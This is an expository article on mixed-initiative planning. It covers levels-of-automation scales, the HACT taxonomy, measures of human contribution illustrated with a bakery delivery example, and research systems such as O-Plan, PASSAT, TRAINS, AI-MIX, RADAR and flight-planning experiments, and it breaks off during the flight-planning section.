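# Mixed-initiative planning: what people contributed to machine-generated plans

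## Planning with a machine, and how to count what each side contributes

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a computer program can both propose, change or question parts of a plan. Researchers began building such planning assistants in the 1990s, and similar systems have since appeared in missile strike planning, drone control, factories and, most recently, agents that run on language models. Their designers hope that the person and the program will make a better plan together than either would alone. How much a system lets people contribute is a separate question from how much they do contribute, and the answer to both depends on what counts as a contribution.

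### Plans, schedules and the search for them

An imaginary bakery has one van and three customers: a school, a café and a hospital. The drive from the bakery takes 10 minutes to the school, 15 to the café and 20 to the hospital. The drive from the school takes 15 minutes to the hospital and 20 to the café, and the drive from the hospital to the café takes 10.

A plan is a set of actions, chosen and ordered to reach a goal. Here the goal is bread at all three doors and the van back home. A schedule attaches times and resources to the actions, so that the van leaves at 7:00 and reaches the school at 7:10. The two words overlap in everyday use, but researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish them by how much choice of action remains. Rintanen, in *A brief overview of temporal planning in AI*, describes scheduling as the case where the tasks are already given. If the bakery could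 also send a cyclist, or ask the café to collect its own order, somebody would have to choose which actions to take, which is planning in the stricter sense. Smith, Frank and Jónsson, in *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*, found that planning research had concentrated on problems with many layers of such choices, while scheduling research had concentrated on much larger problems with few choices but a difficult ordering. They thought many practical problems lie somewhere in between.

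A constraint is a condition that an acceptable plan must meet. For example, if the café does not open until 7:30, the van must not arrive earlier. An objective function is the formula a planning program uses to score plans. The bakery's program uses the simplest one available, total minutes of driving, and a lower score is better. The van can visit the three customers in six different orders. The times below ignore unloading.

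| Order of stops | Minutes driven | Reaches hospital | Reaches café |
|---|---|---|---|
| School, hospital, café | 50 | 7:25 | 7:35 |
| Café, hospital, school | 50 | 7:25 | 7:15 |
| School, café, hospital | 60 | 7:40 | 7:30 |
| Hospital, café, school | 60 | 7:20 | 7:30 |
| Hospital, school, café | 70 | 7:20 | 7:55 |
| Café, school, hospital | 70 | 7:50 | 7:15 |

Two routes tie at 50 minutes. The café's opening time rules out one of them, so the program returns school, hospital, café.

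Going through the possibilities in this way is called search. A program can check six orders one by one, but ten customers give 3,628,800 orders and fifteen give more than 1.3 trillion. Planning programs therefore often use heuristics, rules of thumb that limit the search to promising possibilities. A program might start from some route, swap pairs of stops, and keep each swap that shortens the drive. This is fast, but the program stops at the first route that no single swap improves, even if a quite different route is shorter. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, an MIT thesis on supervising several robotic vehicles at once, likewise notes that heuristic planners usually find a workable answer but don't guarantee the best one.

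### Why designers kept people in planning

Now suppose that the hospital kitchen needs its bread by 7:20, but nobody entered this deadline into the program. The route the program returns gets the bread there at 7:25 and still has the best possible score, because the formula counts only driving minutes.

Human-factors researchers call this weakness brittleness, meaning that a program tends to fail when the situation involves something its designers did not model. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, attributes it to how engineers build optimization programs, which use only the measurable variables that somebody judged critical at the design stage. Her example is a route planner that finds the quickest path between two points but has no data on an accident or a storm along the way, so its best path may be poor or even impossible. Clare adds that the weights in the formula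 are also usually fixed in advance, so even a program that includes the right variables can trade them off in proportions that no longer suit the mission.

Cummings's other reason is that it is unclear which plan is "optimal" when weather or an enemy's movements are uncertain and priorities shift by the hour. A decent plan that arrives quickly may serve better than a refined one based on outdated assumptions. In those conditions, more computation does not replace a person's judgment of whether a plan is good enough.

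Not every engineer accepts this. Cummings reports that many control system designers regard the human operator as a disturbance that good design should remove, and some evidence supports them. Clare, who favours giving operators more influence, grants that automated planners can be faster and more accurate than people at finding paths and allocating tasks under time pressure. People also have weaknesses, such as fatigue and inconsistency. The disagreement is about how often the factors missing from the formula matter, and whether the operator knows enough to notice them. A planner needs to have spoken to the hospital kitchen, for example, to repair the bakery's route.

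### Levels of automation

Designers who decide to keep a person must then decide what that person does. For several decades, they have usually described the options in terms of levels of automation, a scale from fully manual to fully automatic decision-making. The scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on underwater machines that people steer from a distance. Cummings prints it in this ten-line form:

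1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines.
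10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Specialists call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. If the operator doesn't respond, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

Cummings and Bruni (2009) raise the objection that matters most for planning in *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making*. They argue that the scale mainly ranks who has final authority, touches only indirectly on who works out the solution, and has no level at which a person and a program build or modify a solution together. The list above supports this, since the person works alone at level 1 and the computer supplies the alternatives from level 2 upward. No level describes a baker who fixes the first stop, lets the program fill in the rest and then swaps two stops.

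Other researchers had tried to widen the scale before Cummings and Bruni. Endsley and Kaber's version, which also has ten points, includes a level for "blended" decision-making, and Riley added a second dimension for how much information the automation uses. Cummings and Bruni object that none of these versions specifies how the joint work proceeds or allows different parts of it to be at different levels. According to Clare, Sheridan later also described his own scale as too narrow and stressed that a designer need not assign a whole task to either the person or the machine.

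Cummings defends the scale, noting that nobody meant it as a set of rigid design rules and that it gave engineers with no training in human behaviour a language for comparing designs. It still has that use. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, pairs levels of automation with "team design patterns" as a shared vocabulary for designers. However, a single number is too coarse to record who contributed what to a plan.

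### Three roles in place of one scale

Cummings and Bruni's replacement is the human–automation collaboration taxonomy (HACT). It starts from a simple model of decision-making. Sensors or databases supply data, which is analysed to produce elements of a solution. These elements are then evaluated, which may lead to more analysis, and those that survive make up one or more feasible solutions. One solution is selected and goes on to execution unless it is vetoed, in which case the process returns to the start. A person, a program or both may do the analysis, evaluation, selection and vetoing.

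The process has three roles. The generator searches for, identifies and builds full or partial solutions. The decider selects the final solution and has veto power. The moderator keeps the process moving, such as by starting it, prompting for a decision or enforcing a time limit. The generator's and decider's work does not overlap, while the moderator's covers the entire process. The older scale barely distinguishes a program that sets the pace from one that generates the options, but HACT codes them separately.

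Each role has a level of collaboration from 2, where the person holds the role, to −2, where the automation does. Negative levels are not worse than positive ones. The decider's level depends on who may choose a solution and who may veto one, and neither side can overrule the other's veto.

| Level | Moderator or generator | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The person | The person makes the final decision; the automation cannot veto |
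| 1 | Mixed, with more from the person | Either can make the final decision; only the person can veto |
| 0 | Equal shares | Either can make the final decision; either can veto |
| −1 | Mixed, with more from the automation | Either can make the final decision; only the automation can veto |
| −2 | The automation | The automation makes the final decision; the person cannot veto |

Three numbers then describe a system, in the order moderator, generator, decider. Cummings and Bruni give (2, 1, 2) to a route-planning tool in which the operator picks the start, the goal and every point between, while the software checks fuel and warns of restricted zones. Clare, whose thesis Cummings supervised, codes a simulator for controlling several unmanned vehicles as (2, −1, 1). The operator decides when to replan, but the middle number is negative because the operator cannot change the criteria by which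 the program judges plans and can alter a plan only by asking the program to fit in particular tasks.

The Patriot, an American missile defence system, is the clearest example of why one number is not enough. Cummings and Bruni code it (−2, −2, 1). The automation detects a target, works out the response and controls the timing. It notifies the operator, allows about 15 seconds for a veto, and fires if none comes. This is level 6 on the ten-level scale, which a designer might read as a reasonable compromise. The three numbers show that the operator has the larger role in the final decision but no part in the steps before it. Cummings and Bruni report that the system killed three NATO airmen because operators could not establish within the 15 seconds that the targets were friendly aircraft.

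Cummings and Bruni suggest raising the decider to 2, so that nothing fires without a human decision, and moving the generator towards joint work. They would leave the moderator automated, since a person has no time to manage the process during an interception. If the operator cannot identify a target in 15 seconds, requiring consent protects friendly aircraft but also lets some real missiles through, a drawback the codes do not show. They concede that some time-critical settings may need a system coded (−2, −2, −2), but doubt that anyone can build a safe one while the algorithms remain fallible.

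They also acknowledge that the taxonomy describes a system after the fact, does not predict how a new design will perform, and leaves out communication delays, the transparency of the automation, and whether the levels should change during use. They applied it to three interfaces for matching Tomahawk missiles to targets. The interfaces' codes differed only in the level of the generator role, but one interface also replaced tables of raw data with graphics, so the comparison cannot isolate that role's effect.

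A limit that matters more for counting contributions is that the generator's level merges different activities. Cummings and Bruni give two examples of shared generation. In one, a person sets several constraints and the program searches within them. In the other, the program proposes a set of solutions and the person narrows it down. Both count as mixed, although the person shapes the options in the first and picks from a finished list in the second. The code also describes the system, not a particular session with it, so an operator who approves every draft from a system coded 0 contributes less than one would infer from the code.

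### Five kinds of contribution

A finer vocabulary separates five things that people do to a plan. The bakery can illustrate all of them.

- Guidance shapes what the machine will propose, through goals, constraints, priorities or the region to search. The baker tells the program that the hospital needs its bread by 7:20.
- Choice among options is picking one of several plans that the machine has drawn up. The program displays its three shortest routes and the baker takes the second.
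- An edit changes part of a plan that the machine drafted. The baker swaps the last two stops.
- Origination supplies a plan, or a part of one, that the machine had not proposed. The baker sends the café's order by bicycle, which the program never considered.
- Ratification accepts the machine's proposal unchanged.

One act can count as two kinds of contribution. Adding a step to the program's draft edits the plan and also originates a small part of it, whereas deleting a step is only an edit. Ratification can be anything from a careful check that finds nothing wrong to a reflexive click. An operator who lets the Patriot's clock run out has in effect ratified the launch, whether or not they had formed a view.

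### Four measures and what escapes them

Researchers can measure these activities in several ways. The share of proposals accepted unchanged measures ratification. The share of steps in the final plan that the person proposed first measures origination of parts, and the number of complete alternatives from each side measures origination of whole plans. Researchers can also compare the quality of the joint plan with that of the plan the machine would have produced alone.

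An invented example shows how much the first three measures can differ. A bakery's program drafts ten steps for the van. The baker deletes a return trip for a second load and adds two steps, collecting empty trays at the hospital and refuelling on the way home. The final plan has 11 steps, of which the baker contributed 2, or 18%. The other two measures are both zero, because the baker accepted no proposal unchanged and offered no complete alternative, since an edited draft is still the machine's draft.

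If the baker makes changes of this size on twenty mornings running, the acceptance rate is 0 out of 20, which makes it look as if the baker never goes along with the machine, even though 82% of the steps carried out came from it. The step count, in turn, depends on how finely the work is divided. Counting refuelling as two steps, driving to the pump and filling the tank, raises the human share from 2 in 11 to 3 in 12, or 25%, with no change in what the van does. Steps that appeared on the screen first also count as the machine's, even if the baker would have written them down unprompted.

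More invented cases, each starting from ten-step drafts, give these results:

| What the baker does | Proposals accepted unchanged | Final steps first proposed by the baker | Complete alternatives, machine to baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the draft | 1 of 1 | 0 of 10 | 1 to 0 |
| Picks one of three drafts | 1 of 3 | 0 of 10 | 3 to 0 |
| Deletes one step, adds two | 0 of 1 | 2 of 11 | 1 to 0 |
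| Reorders the steps, adds none | 0 of 1 | 0 of 10 | 1 to 0 |
| Discards the draft, writes ten new steps | 0 of 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 to 1 |
| Sets a constraint, then accepts the draft | 1 of 1 | 0 of 10 | 1 to 0 |

The top and bottom rows are identical, though the two bakers may have had very different effects on the plan. In the three-stop example, the program proposes school, hospital, café when it has no guidance. If the baker first enters the hospital's 7:20 deadline, only the routes that start at the hospital qualify, and the program proposes the shorter one, which is hospital, café, school. The baker's one sentence changed the position of every stop. If the baker then accepts the proposal unchanged, all three counts are the same as for someone who accepted a proposal without reading it.

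Counting the constraints that people enter does not solve the problem. An 8:00 deadline for the hospital counts as one constraint, just as the 7:20 deadline does, but it changes nothing because the original route arrives at 7:25. To measure a constraint's effect, a researcher who has a log of the inputs can run the program again without it and compare the plans. Removing the 7:20 deadline moves all three stops, while removing the 8:00 deadline moves none. The rerun requires the same software version and data, which an experimenter can keep but a field study often lacks.

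The gain measure can detect the effect of guidance because it compares whole plans, but the result depends on how the plans are scored. If only driving time counts, the baker's deadline made the plan worse, since it raised driving time from 50 minutes to 60. Suppose an evaluator also adds a penalty of *w* driving minutes for each minute that the hospital's bread is late. The unaided plan, which is five minutes late, then scores 50 + 5*w*, and the guided plan scores 60, where lower is better. The gain from the baker's guidance is therefore 5*w* − 10, which is positive if the evaluator treats a late minute as worse than two minutes of driving and negative if the evaluator treats it as less bad.

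Clare describes a case of this difficulty. Forest and colleagues had people schedule missions for several unmanned aircraft with an algorithm's help, and some of the interfaces let them adjust the weights in its objective function. The instructions stressed mission time and target value, and the plans that scored best on those measures came from an interface without that control. The participants explained afterwards that they had set their own tolerance for risk and weighed factors outside the score. The experiment had only six participants, so it cannot establish how common this is. A low gain may still mean that people planned badly or that they were pursuing something the score left out, and the gain alone is not enough to tell which.

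## Planning assistants from the 1990s on, and how they divided the work

Most of the evidence about early mixed-initiative planners comes from the people who built them. Their papers describe what a user could do and often reproduce a sample session, but few include counts of what users did. The designs also changed. In O-Plan, from the 1990s, the person and the program had equal authority over one plan, while in some later systems people write the plan and the program only checks or completes it.

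### One plan, two authors

O-Plan was a planner from the University of Edinburgh. In *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan*, Tate treats a plan as a set of constraints on what may still happen. The person and the program both add or relax constraints until few possibilities are left. If the baker fixes the school as the van's first stop, two of the six routes remain, and any constraint the program adds next applies to those two. O-Plan can hold several partial plans at once.

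An agenda lists what remains to be settled, such as the choice of a vehicle. Either the person or the program can take an item from the agenda or add one for the other. For example, a person can add an item asking the program to work out the timings, and the program can request a human decision in the same way. The same kind of routine checks every change, whoever makes it, which keeps the plan consistent. Tate writes that the architecture puts neither side "in charge", although an organisation can set priorities that give one of them the lead.

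The division of work still varied with the kind of decision. People would normally set the mission and compare the broad options. The program would normally choose the next agenda item, though a person could overrule it, and would work out the detailed consequences of each change. Both could make decisions about the plan's main components.

Users could do much less through the screen than the architecture allowed. Tate's immediate target was a five-entry menu, opened by pressing a button. Two entries displayed the plan or the state of the world, and another closed the menu. A fourth opened the program's internal data, with a warning not to alter the plan improperly. The last let the user settle an open choice, such as which truck to send, by picking a value, ranking the values or ruling some out. The user worked in a what-if layer and could abandon the changes without harm. If the program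 prompted the user for a choice and the user declined, the program made the choice.

The user could choose among the planner's options and narrow them, but had no safe way to add a step that the planner lacked. Tate names flexible plan editing as an eventual aim. The paper describes a design and does not report a trial of it.

### Libraries, templates and sketches

People often plan by reusing old plans. Veloso and Mulvehill describe ForMAT, a program that supported this by storing the plans its users built and letting them search and browse the collection. Their project connected ForMAT to Prodigy/Analogy, an automated planner that can build a plan from scratch or adapt an old one. Each stored plan included its rationale, a record of why its steps were there. Users supplied part of this record by stating and linking their objectives.

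A planner can use the rationale for a plan to work out what it may change. For example, an old bakery plan might send the van to the hospital first because of a 7:20 deadline. If the hospital has since dropped the deadline, a planner with the rationale can reorder the stops, but one with only the route cannot determine whether the order matters.

This arrangement complicates any count of contributions. A person, possibly someone other than the current user, wrote the steps that the planner offers months earlier. Because the steps appear on the screen as the machine's proposal, a count of who proposed each step first would credit the machine instead of the people who wrote the library, who contribute to plans they never see.

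PASSAT, from the research institute SRI International, also starts from a library, but the user writes the plan. The name is short for a plan-authoring system based on sketches, advice and templates. Myers, Tyson and colleagues (*PASSAT*, 2002) intended it for fields where experts can write down a core of planning knowledge but people still need a good deal of control. The motivating case was special forces missions. Each template, based on a standard procedure or an earlier plan, breaks a task into subtasks and records the conditions they must meet.

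Myers, Jarvis and colleagues describe the process step by step in *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*. For each task, the user can apply a template, write the subtasks by hand, sketch a solution or drop the task. If the user applies a template, the program copies its subtasks and constraints into the plan and adds the unfinished work to an agenda. It then checks the constraints. When something needs a value, such as a location, the program lists the values that satisfy every constraint, but the user may enter another. The user can also tell the program to ignore a failed constraint, perhaps because they have newer information or think the rule is too strict for the situation.

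A sketch is a rough outline, with some tasks only partly specified and some much more detailed than others. The program returns possible completions for the user to choose from. If the templates allow no completion, it identifies the problems and suggests repairs, and the user decides which to make. Advice works at a higher level. A user might require that a mission use at most three landing zones, all within a mile of the hostages. The program then flags any step that breaks this rule.

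PASSAT therefore lets users do anything from guiding the planner to originating parts of the plan, but they can also contribute very little by switching on automatic expansion and accepting the result. Myers and colleagues treat the templates as guidelines and consider the freedom to depart from them critical wherever nobody can write a complete and correct set. Their paper reports no user study, so it does not show how often users needed that freedom.

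### What people do when one of them plays the assistant

A group at the University of Rochester had better evidence because it began by recording people. In its TRAINS project, one person acted as the manager of a railroad freight system and planned shipments by talking to an assistant. *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers*, which draws on these recordings, explains that the assistant was a person playing the role of the system. The recordings show how a manager and an assistant divide planning talk when the assistant is as intelligent as the manager.

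In *TRAINS-95*, Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) informally classified the utterances in one hour of planning conversation. They found that 23% suggested courses of action and 25% evaluated or compared options. The rest served other purposes, such as establishing the state of the world, clearing up misunderstandings and discussing how to tackle the problem. A planning program that only generates steps could not take part in most of that conversation.

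Chu-Carroll and Brown, in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, went further and counted who made the proposals. They distinguished task initiative from dialogue initiative. A speaker has the task initiative in a turn that proposes an action, such as sending an engine to a particular town, or a way of approaching the problem. A speaker who leads only the conversation, for instance by pointing out that another engine already occupies the track, has the dialogue initiative. They labelled every turn in the 1991 TRAINS recordings and then in samples from other collections.

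| Recordings | Speaker counted | Turns with task initiative | Turns with dialogue initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS, 1991 | Assistant | 41 of 1,042 (3.9%) | 29.8% |
| TRAINS, 1993 | Assistant | 37 of 256 (14.4%) | 39.5% |
| Airline reservations | Travel agent | 194 of 332 (58.4%) | 58.1% |
| Instructions for a map | Instruction giver | 320 of 320 (100%) | 86.6% |

In the 1991 recordings, the assistant led the conversation in nearly a third of the turns but proposed what to do in fewer than one in twenty-five. The manager proposed almost all the actions, while the assistant supplied facts and objections. The travel agent, who can see which flights have seats, proposed far more than the assistant did. The balance seems to depend on who holds the information and what role each person has, so there is no single natural ratio for a planning program to imitate.

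The proportions for task initiative are uncertain. Two more coders labelled about a tenth of the 1991 dialogues, and the three agreed with a kappa of 0.57. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers commonly want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Chu-Carroll and Brown point out that kappa is unreliable when one label is very common, as it is here. Even so, a few disputed turns could change a total of 41 considerably.

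### TRAINS-95 and a manager with three trains

The Rochester group then built a program to take the assistant's place. TRAINS-95 displays a map of cities and rail lines in the eastern United States, and the user has to get trains to certain cities. The user can speak, type or click. The program replies in speech and text and draws its routes on the map. It can also interrupt the user's line of thought by reporting bad weather or track repairs on a route.

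Ferguson and colleagues describe the program's method as "look then leap". The program identifies the goal under discussion, gathers whatever constraints the user has given, and produces a complete route as soon as it can. The user or the program then criticises the route. Traditional planners of the time tended to put off decisions for as long as possible. Ferguson and colleagues thought that people collaborate better when they have something to criticise, and compared the early route to the straw man that a committee puts up to focus its discussion.

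In the published session, a manager tells the program that trains are needed in Detroit, Syracuse and Montreal, then proposes Chicago as the starting point for the Detroit train. The program draws a route and warns that weather at Toledo will add five hours, which the manager accepts. For Syracuse, the manager proposes the train in Atlanta. The planner cannot find a route, so the program prompts the manager for one, and finding one takes two attempts. Finally, the manager sends a train from Philadelphia to Montreal.

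| Route the program drew | Stops the manager had named | Program's warning | Manager's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago to Detroit | None | Bad weather at Toledo | Accepted |
| Atlanta to Syracuse | Charleston, Pittsburgh | Construction at Cincinnati | Asked for Charleston and Buffalo |
| Atlanta to Syracuse, redrawn | Charleston, Buffalo | None | Accepted |
| Philadelphia to Montreal | None | None | Accepted |

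The program drew four routes and the manager accepted three of them unchanged, a ratification rate of 75%. The manager also chose which train would serve which city, all three times, and the program never proposed a pairing. The manager mostly approved the program's work if we count routes, but made every main decision if we count pairings.

The designers deliberately wrote a weak route planner so that the user, as manager, would have to step in, although a perfect one would have been easy to write for so small a map. *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue*, by Allen, Miller and colleagues, explains that the planner could not find a route of more than four hops unless the user named an intermediate city, and that it chose at random among the routes it did find. *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation* (Stent and Allen, 1997) reports that each of the five test tasks included one route longer than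 four hops. A user therefore had to name at least one city in every task to finish it.

In TRAINS-95, people supplied a missing piece when the program could not go on without it, but this does not show how much they would contribute to a competent planner's work. Ferguson and colleagues argued that even a perfect planner would need the conversation, because users never fully state their goals in advance. In their example, a delay at Toledo, the program could not determine whether five hours mattered, and the manager never explained why it didn't.

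Allen and colleagues published a rougher session that shows a different problem with counting. A user had asked for a train from Detroit to Washington, and the program reported delays at Scranton and Baltimore. The user replied, "No," and asked for a route via Cincinnati. The speech recogniser turned "no" into "now" and missed "Cincinnati". The program first treated the reply as an extension of the route, but the train was no longer in Detroit and no other train was there. It then reinterpreted the reply as a correction meant to avoid the delayed cities, and drew a new route around them. The user accepted it and gave up on Cincinnati. A log of the program's side would show that the user accepted the proposal unchanged, but not that the user had asked for Cincinnati.

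### What the TRAINS evaluations measured

TRAINS-95 is unusual among these systems because its builders tested it on newcomers. Sixteen undergraduates watched a tutorial of about two and a half minutes, practised briefly, and did five routing tasks each. They alternated between speech and the keyboard for the first four tasks and could choose for the fifth, where 12 picked speech. Allen and colleagues measured how long it took to reach a solution and how good the solution was, judged by how long the trains would take to travel the routes.

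The students reached the stated goals in 73 of 80 tasks. Speech took 68% as long as the keyboard and produced plans of similar quality, although the recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong. Ferguson and colleagues suspected this was a record for untrained users of an AI planning system, but noted that the task was very simple.

All seven failures happened with speech input. In three, the student misunderstood what the program had done and stopped too early. In the other four, the program proposed an inefficient route, the student rejected it, and recognition errors turned the rejection into an acceptance. Later attempts to improve the route extended it past its destination. Because the program could mishear a rejection, the person had less control than the design suggests. The Rochester group took these cases as a sign that the program needed to handle corrections better.

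The next version, TRAINS-96, added realistic distances and made routes easier to change. Stent and Allen tested it on sixteen new users, and 17 of the 64 sessions ended without meeting the goals. In seven of those 17, the user had met every goal, then altered a route and no longer met one of them, so easier editing evidently gave users more chances to damage a finished plan. The failure rate is higher than for TRAINS-95, but the two are not directly comparable because about half of the 1996 tasks ran with some of the error-correcting software switched off.

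### Reversing the roles: AI-MIX

Researchers at Arizona State University later asked what a planning program could do for people who write the plan themselves. In *AI-MIX*, Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues call this a "reversed mixed initiative planning problem". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, planned day tours of American cities. The person who wanted the tour listed what it should include, such as a show and an Italian dinner, and set limits on cost and time. Workers then added activities in their own words.

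The program picks out the verbs and place names in each suggestion and matches them to a small model of what tourists do. Each action has conditions, which the program adds to a public to-do list. If somebody suggests visiting a museum, the list gains items for how to get there, the entrance fee and the opening hours. The program also flags activities that exceed the limits. Workers can criticise each other's suggestions too, and the interface shows their criticisms in the same form as the program's.

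People thus originate all the activities, while the program influences what they work on next. Manikonda and colleagues compared three versions of the interface: one without automatic criticism, one that checked only cost and duration, and a full version that also used the model of tourist actions. In a one-day comparison on two cities, the full version received four responses and the version without criticism received none. In a two-day comparison on six cities, the full version received 39 responses, against 28 for the version that checked only cost and duration. The full version also left more items open, 10.5 per task against 3.83, as expected from a program that keeps adding items.

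The finding most relevant to the division of work is that workers acted on 7 of the program's 45 criticisms but on none of the 8 from other workers. Manikonda and colleagues suggest that workers found the program's criticisms more useful, but acknowledge that those criticisms may just have been easier to fix. The data can't settle which explanation is right, and the difference could be chance. If the seven fixes had been spread at random among all 53 criticisms, there would have been about a 29% chance that none addressed the eight from workers. The final comparisons are based on 35 workers, and Manikonda and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary.

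### RADAR and the students' degree plans

The same laboratory then built RADAR (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) for a fire chief planning the response to a large fire. The chief chooses a goal and writes the actions, such as calling an ambulance to the site. The program shows which resources are available and which steps any successful plan must include. One button checks the chief's plan for actions that cannot work. Another repairs the plan by inserting missing steps while keeping the chief's steps in order, and a third suggests how to complete it.

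The commander can also guide the program at an unusually deep level, by correcting its model of the world. In one worked example, the model requires the commander to alert a station's fire chief before sending either big engines or rescuers. The commander asks for an explanation, accepts the rule for rescuers but rejects it for engines, and the program plans again with the amended rule.

Grover and colleagues contrast their approach with TRAINS and with MAPGEN, a planning tool for the Mars rovers. They write that in those systems the planner is in control and people advise it. In TRAINS-95, this is true of drawing routes but not of choosing which train goes where.

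Fire chiefs are hard to recruit, so the researchers tested similar functions on university students with a tool called iPass. Each participant used it to write two plans of study for a graduate degree, choosing courses, a specialisation and a supervising committee under the university's rules. The 56 participants formed four groups of 13 to 15. One group had only a button that reported whether the plan was valid. Another also had validation, which explained what was wrong with a particular step. A third had suggestions that completed the plan, and the last had both validation and suggestions.

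Only the group with both validation and suggestions was significantly faster than the group with neither. Either one alone gave no significant improvement, although with such small groups the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The recorded times also include filling in a feedback form, so they only approximate planning time. In written comments, participants tended to prefer validation to suggestions because it pointed to a specific error when they were stuck, but this preference was not statistically significant.

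Participants who had suggestions requested them about four times per plan on average, then deleted and added a lot of the plan's contents. Grover and colleagues infer that the program didn't account for preferences nobody had entered. That is plausible, since a program that has only the graduation rules can recommend a valid degree full of courses the student doesn't want. Still, half of the participants with suggestions were happy with their final plan, a larger share than in the other groups. Participants rarely requested the explanations, opening them less than once on average.

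This is the closest any of these studies came to measuring the person's part. But clicks on "add" and "delete" show only that people edited, not how many courses in the final plan the student had thought of and how many remained from the program's draft.

### Sample sessions and unused logs

Allen and colleagues wrote that authors typically construct the examples in papers like theirs by hand to show off particular abilities, so they printed an unedited session full of errors instead. They still chose which session to print, however. The manager who rerouted a train through Buffalo shows that TRAINS-95 could accept a person's idea and act on it, but one session is not enough to tell whether users contributed such ideas in most tasks or only when the planner got stuck.

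The builders mostly wanted to know whether such systems could work at all. In later slides, Ferguson describes the first TRAINS prototype, from 1993 to 1995, as a "feasibility demonstration". Ferguson and Allen (1998) presented its successor, TRIPS, which also plans through spoken conversation, as an integrated system that carries out a task from start to finish. They saw such systems as a chance for "much-needed evaluation based on task performance". That would make planning programs easier to compare, but it would not show who thought of what, since a route through Buffalo takes the same number of hours whether the manager or the planner suggested it.

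The TRAINS-95 software could log and replay every message between its modules, including the user's words and the routes the planner returned. Tate mentions that some of the Edinburgh planners recorded who was responsible for each change, so that the program could revise the plan later. A researcher could have used such records to trace each part of a finished plan to whoever first proposed it, and to count how many parts came from people and how many from the program.

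## Flight-planning experiments on when the machine shows its proposal

Planning assistants of the 1990s usually came in one version, so their builders could not tell how much the design affected what users contributed. In *Design of a System for Cooperative Problem-Solving En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) made three versions of one program, which differed in how much of a route the program proposed and when, and gave each version to ten airline pilots.

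### Rerouting an aircraft around a storm

En-route flight planning means changing the route of an aircraft already in the air. Crews do it often, because storms move, airports close and passengers fall ill. A route across the United States is a chain of named navigational fixes joined by jet routes, which work like highways. The planner has to avoid storms and turbulence without wasting fuel or time, and the weather forecast may be wrong.

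The pilots worked on the Flight-Planning Test Bed, which ran on two monitors. One showed a map with the current weather, a forecast for an hour ahead and up to four routes. The other gave details of each route, such as its arrival time and remaining fuel. The three versions worked as follows:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one fix after another. The program filled in the altitudes that would burn the least fuel and calculated the fuel and time.
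- The constraints version added a search. The pilot could set limits on turbulence and precipitation, choose a destination, and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both tools, but each flight opened with a route that the program had already found, using limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

All the pilots could therefore create a route themselves. Those with the constraints version could also guide a search for one. Those with the automatic version began with a suggested route, and their instructions allowed them to accept it, keep the original plan or develop their own.

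The thirty volunteers, all men, came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers assigned them to versions at random. Each pilot spent about half of a three-hour session learning his version. The pilots then replanned the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud as they worked.

| Flight | What the pilots did (out of 10 per version) | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
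|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Chose the program's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| | Went round the program's side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| | Chose the program's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
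| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Worked out routes in more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| | Went round the program's side | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Pilots with the sketching version never saw the program's route, so their figures are for those who planned the same route, or one on the same side of the storm, on their own.

### What drawing a route made pilots notice

On the Portland flight, all thirty pilots went north of the storm. In both groups with a search tool, nine of the ten pilots took exactly the route the program found. In the sketching group, only two of the ten drew that route, while six stayed further from the storm. Layton and colleagues calculated that a split this uneven would occur less than 0.4% of the time if the version of the software made no difference.

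The researchers trace the difference to a decision at one waypoint. Pilots who sketched the route themselves had to choose there whether to stay north or start turning south towards the destination. To decide, they zoomed in and saw that the shorter leg passed close to the storm's forecast position. They began to discuss what would happen if the storm drifted further than predicted, and several chose the wider path. Eighteen of the twenty pilots with a search tool looked at the finished route on the national map and judged it acceptable. All ten sketchers displayed the jet routes, but only five of the ten pilots with the automatic version did.

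The researchers judged all the northern routes reasonable, so the pilots who accepted the program's route made no mistake, but they had done less of the thinking that might have uncovered one. Layton and colleagues admit that they had a similar lapse when preparing this flight, because they did not foresee that uncertainty about the storm would lead pilots who sketched their routes to choose a different one.

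On the Oakland flight, people who sketched routes unaided chose the slower route more often than those who had help. A line of storms blocked the way, and the gap to the south looked easier, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern one had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketchers had never opened the wind display. With the search tool, nine of ten pilots went north, and with the automatic suggestion all ten did.

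### A flight chosen because the program would fail

For the Cheyenne flight, the researchers used real weather data on which they knew the program would perform badly. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. The program was brittle in that it treated the forecast as certain. When set to allow no turbulence or precipitation, it returned an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown and merged.

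If a pilot set the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, the same program returned a western route, which the researchers considered much better. In the automatic version the designers had set the limits, so pilots had to question a setting they had not chosen to get the better route.

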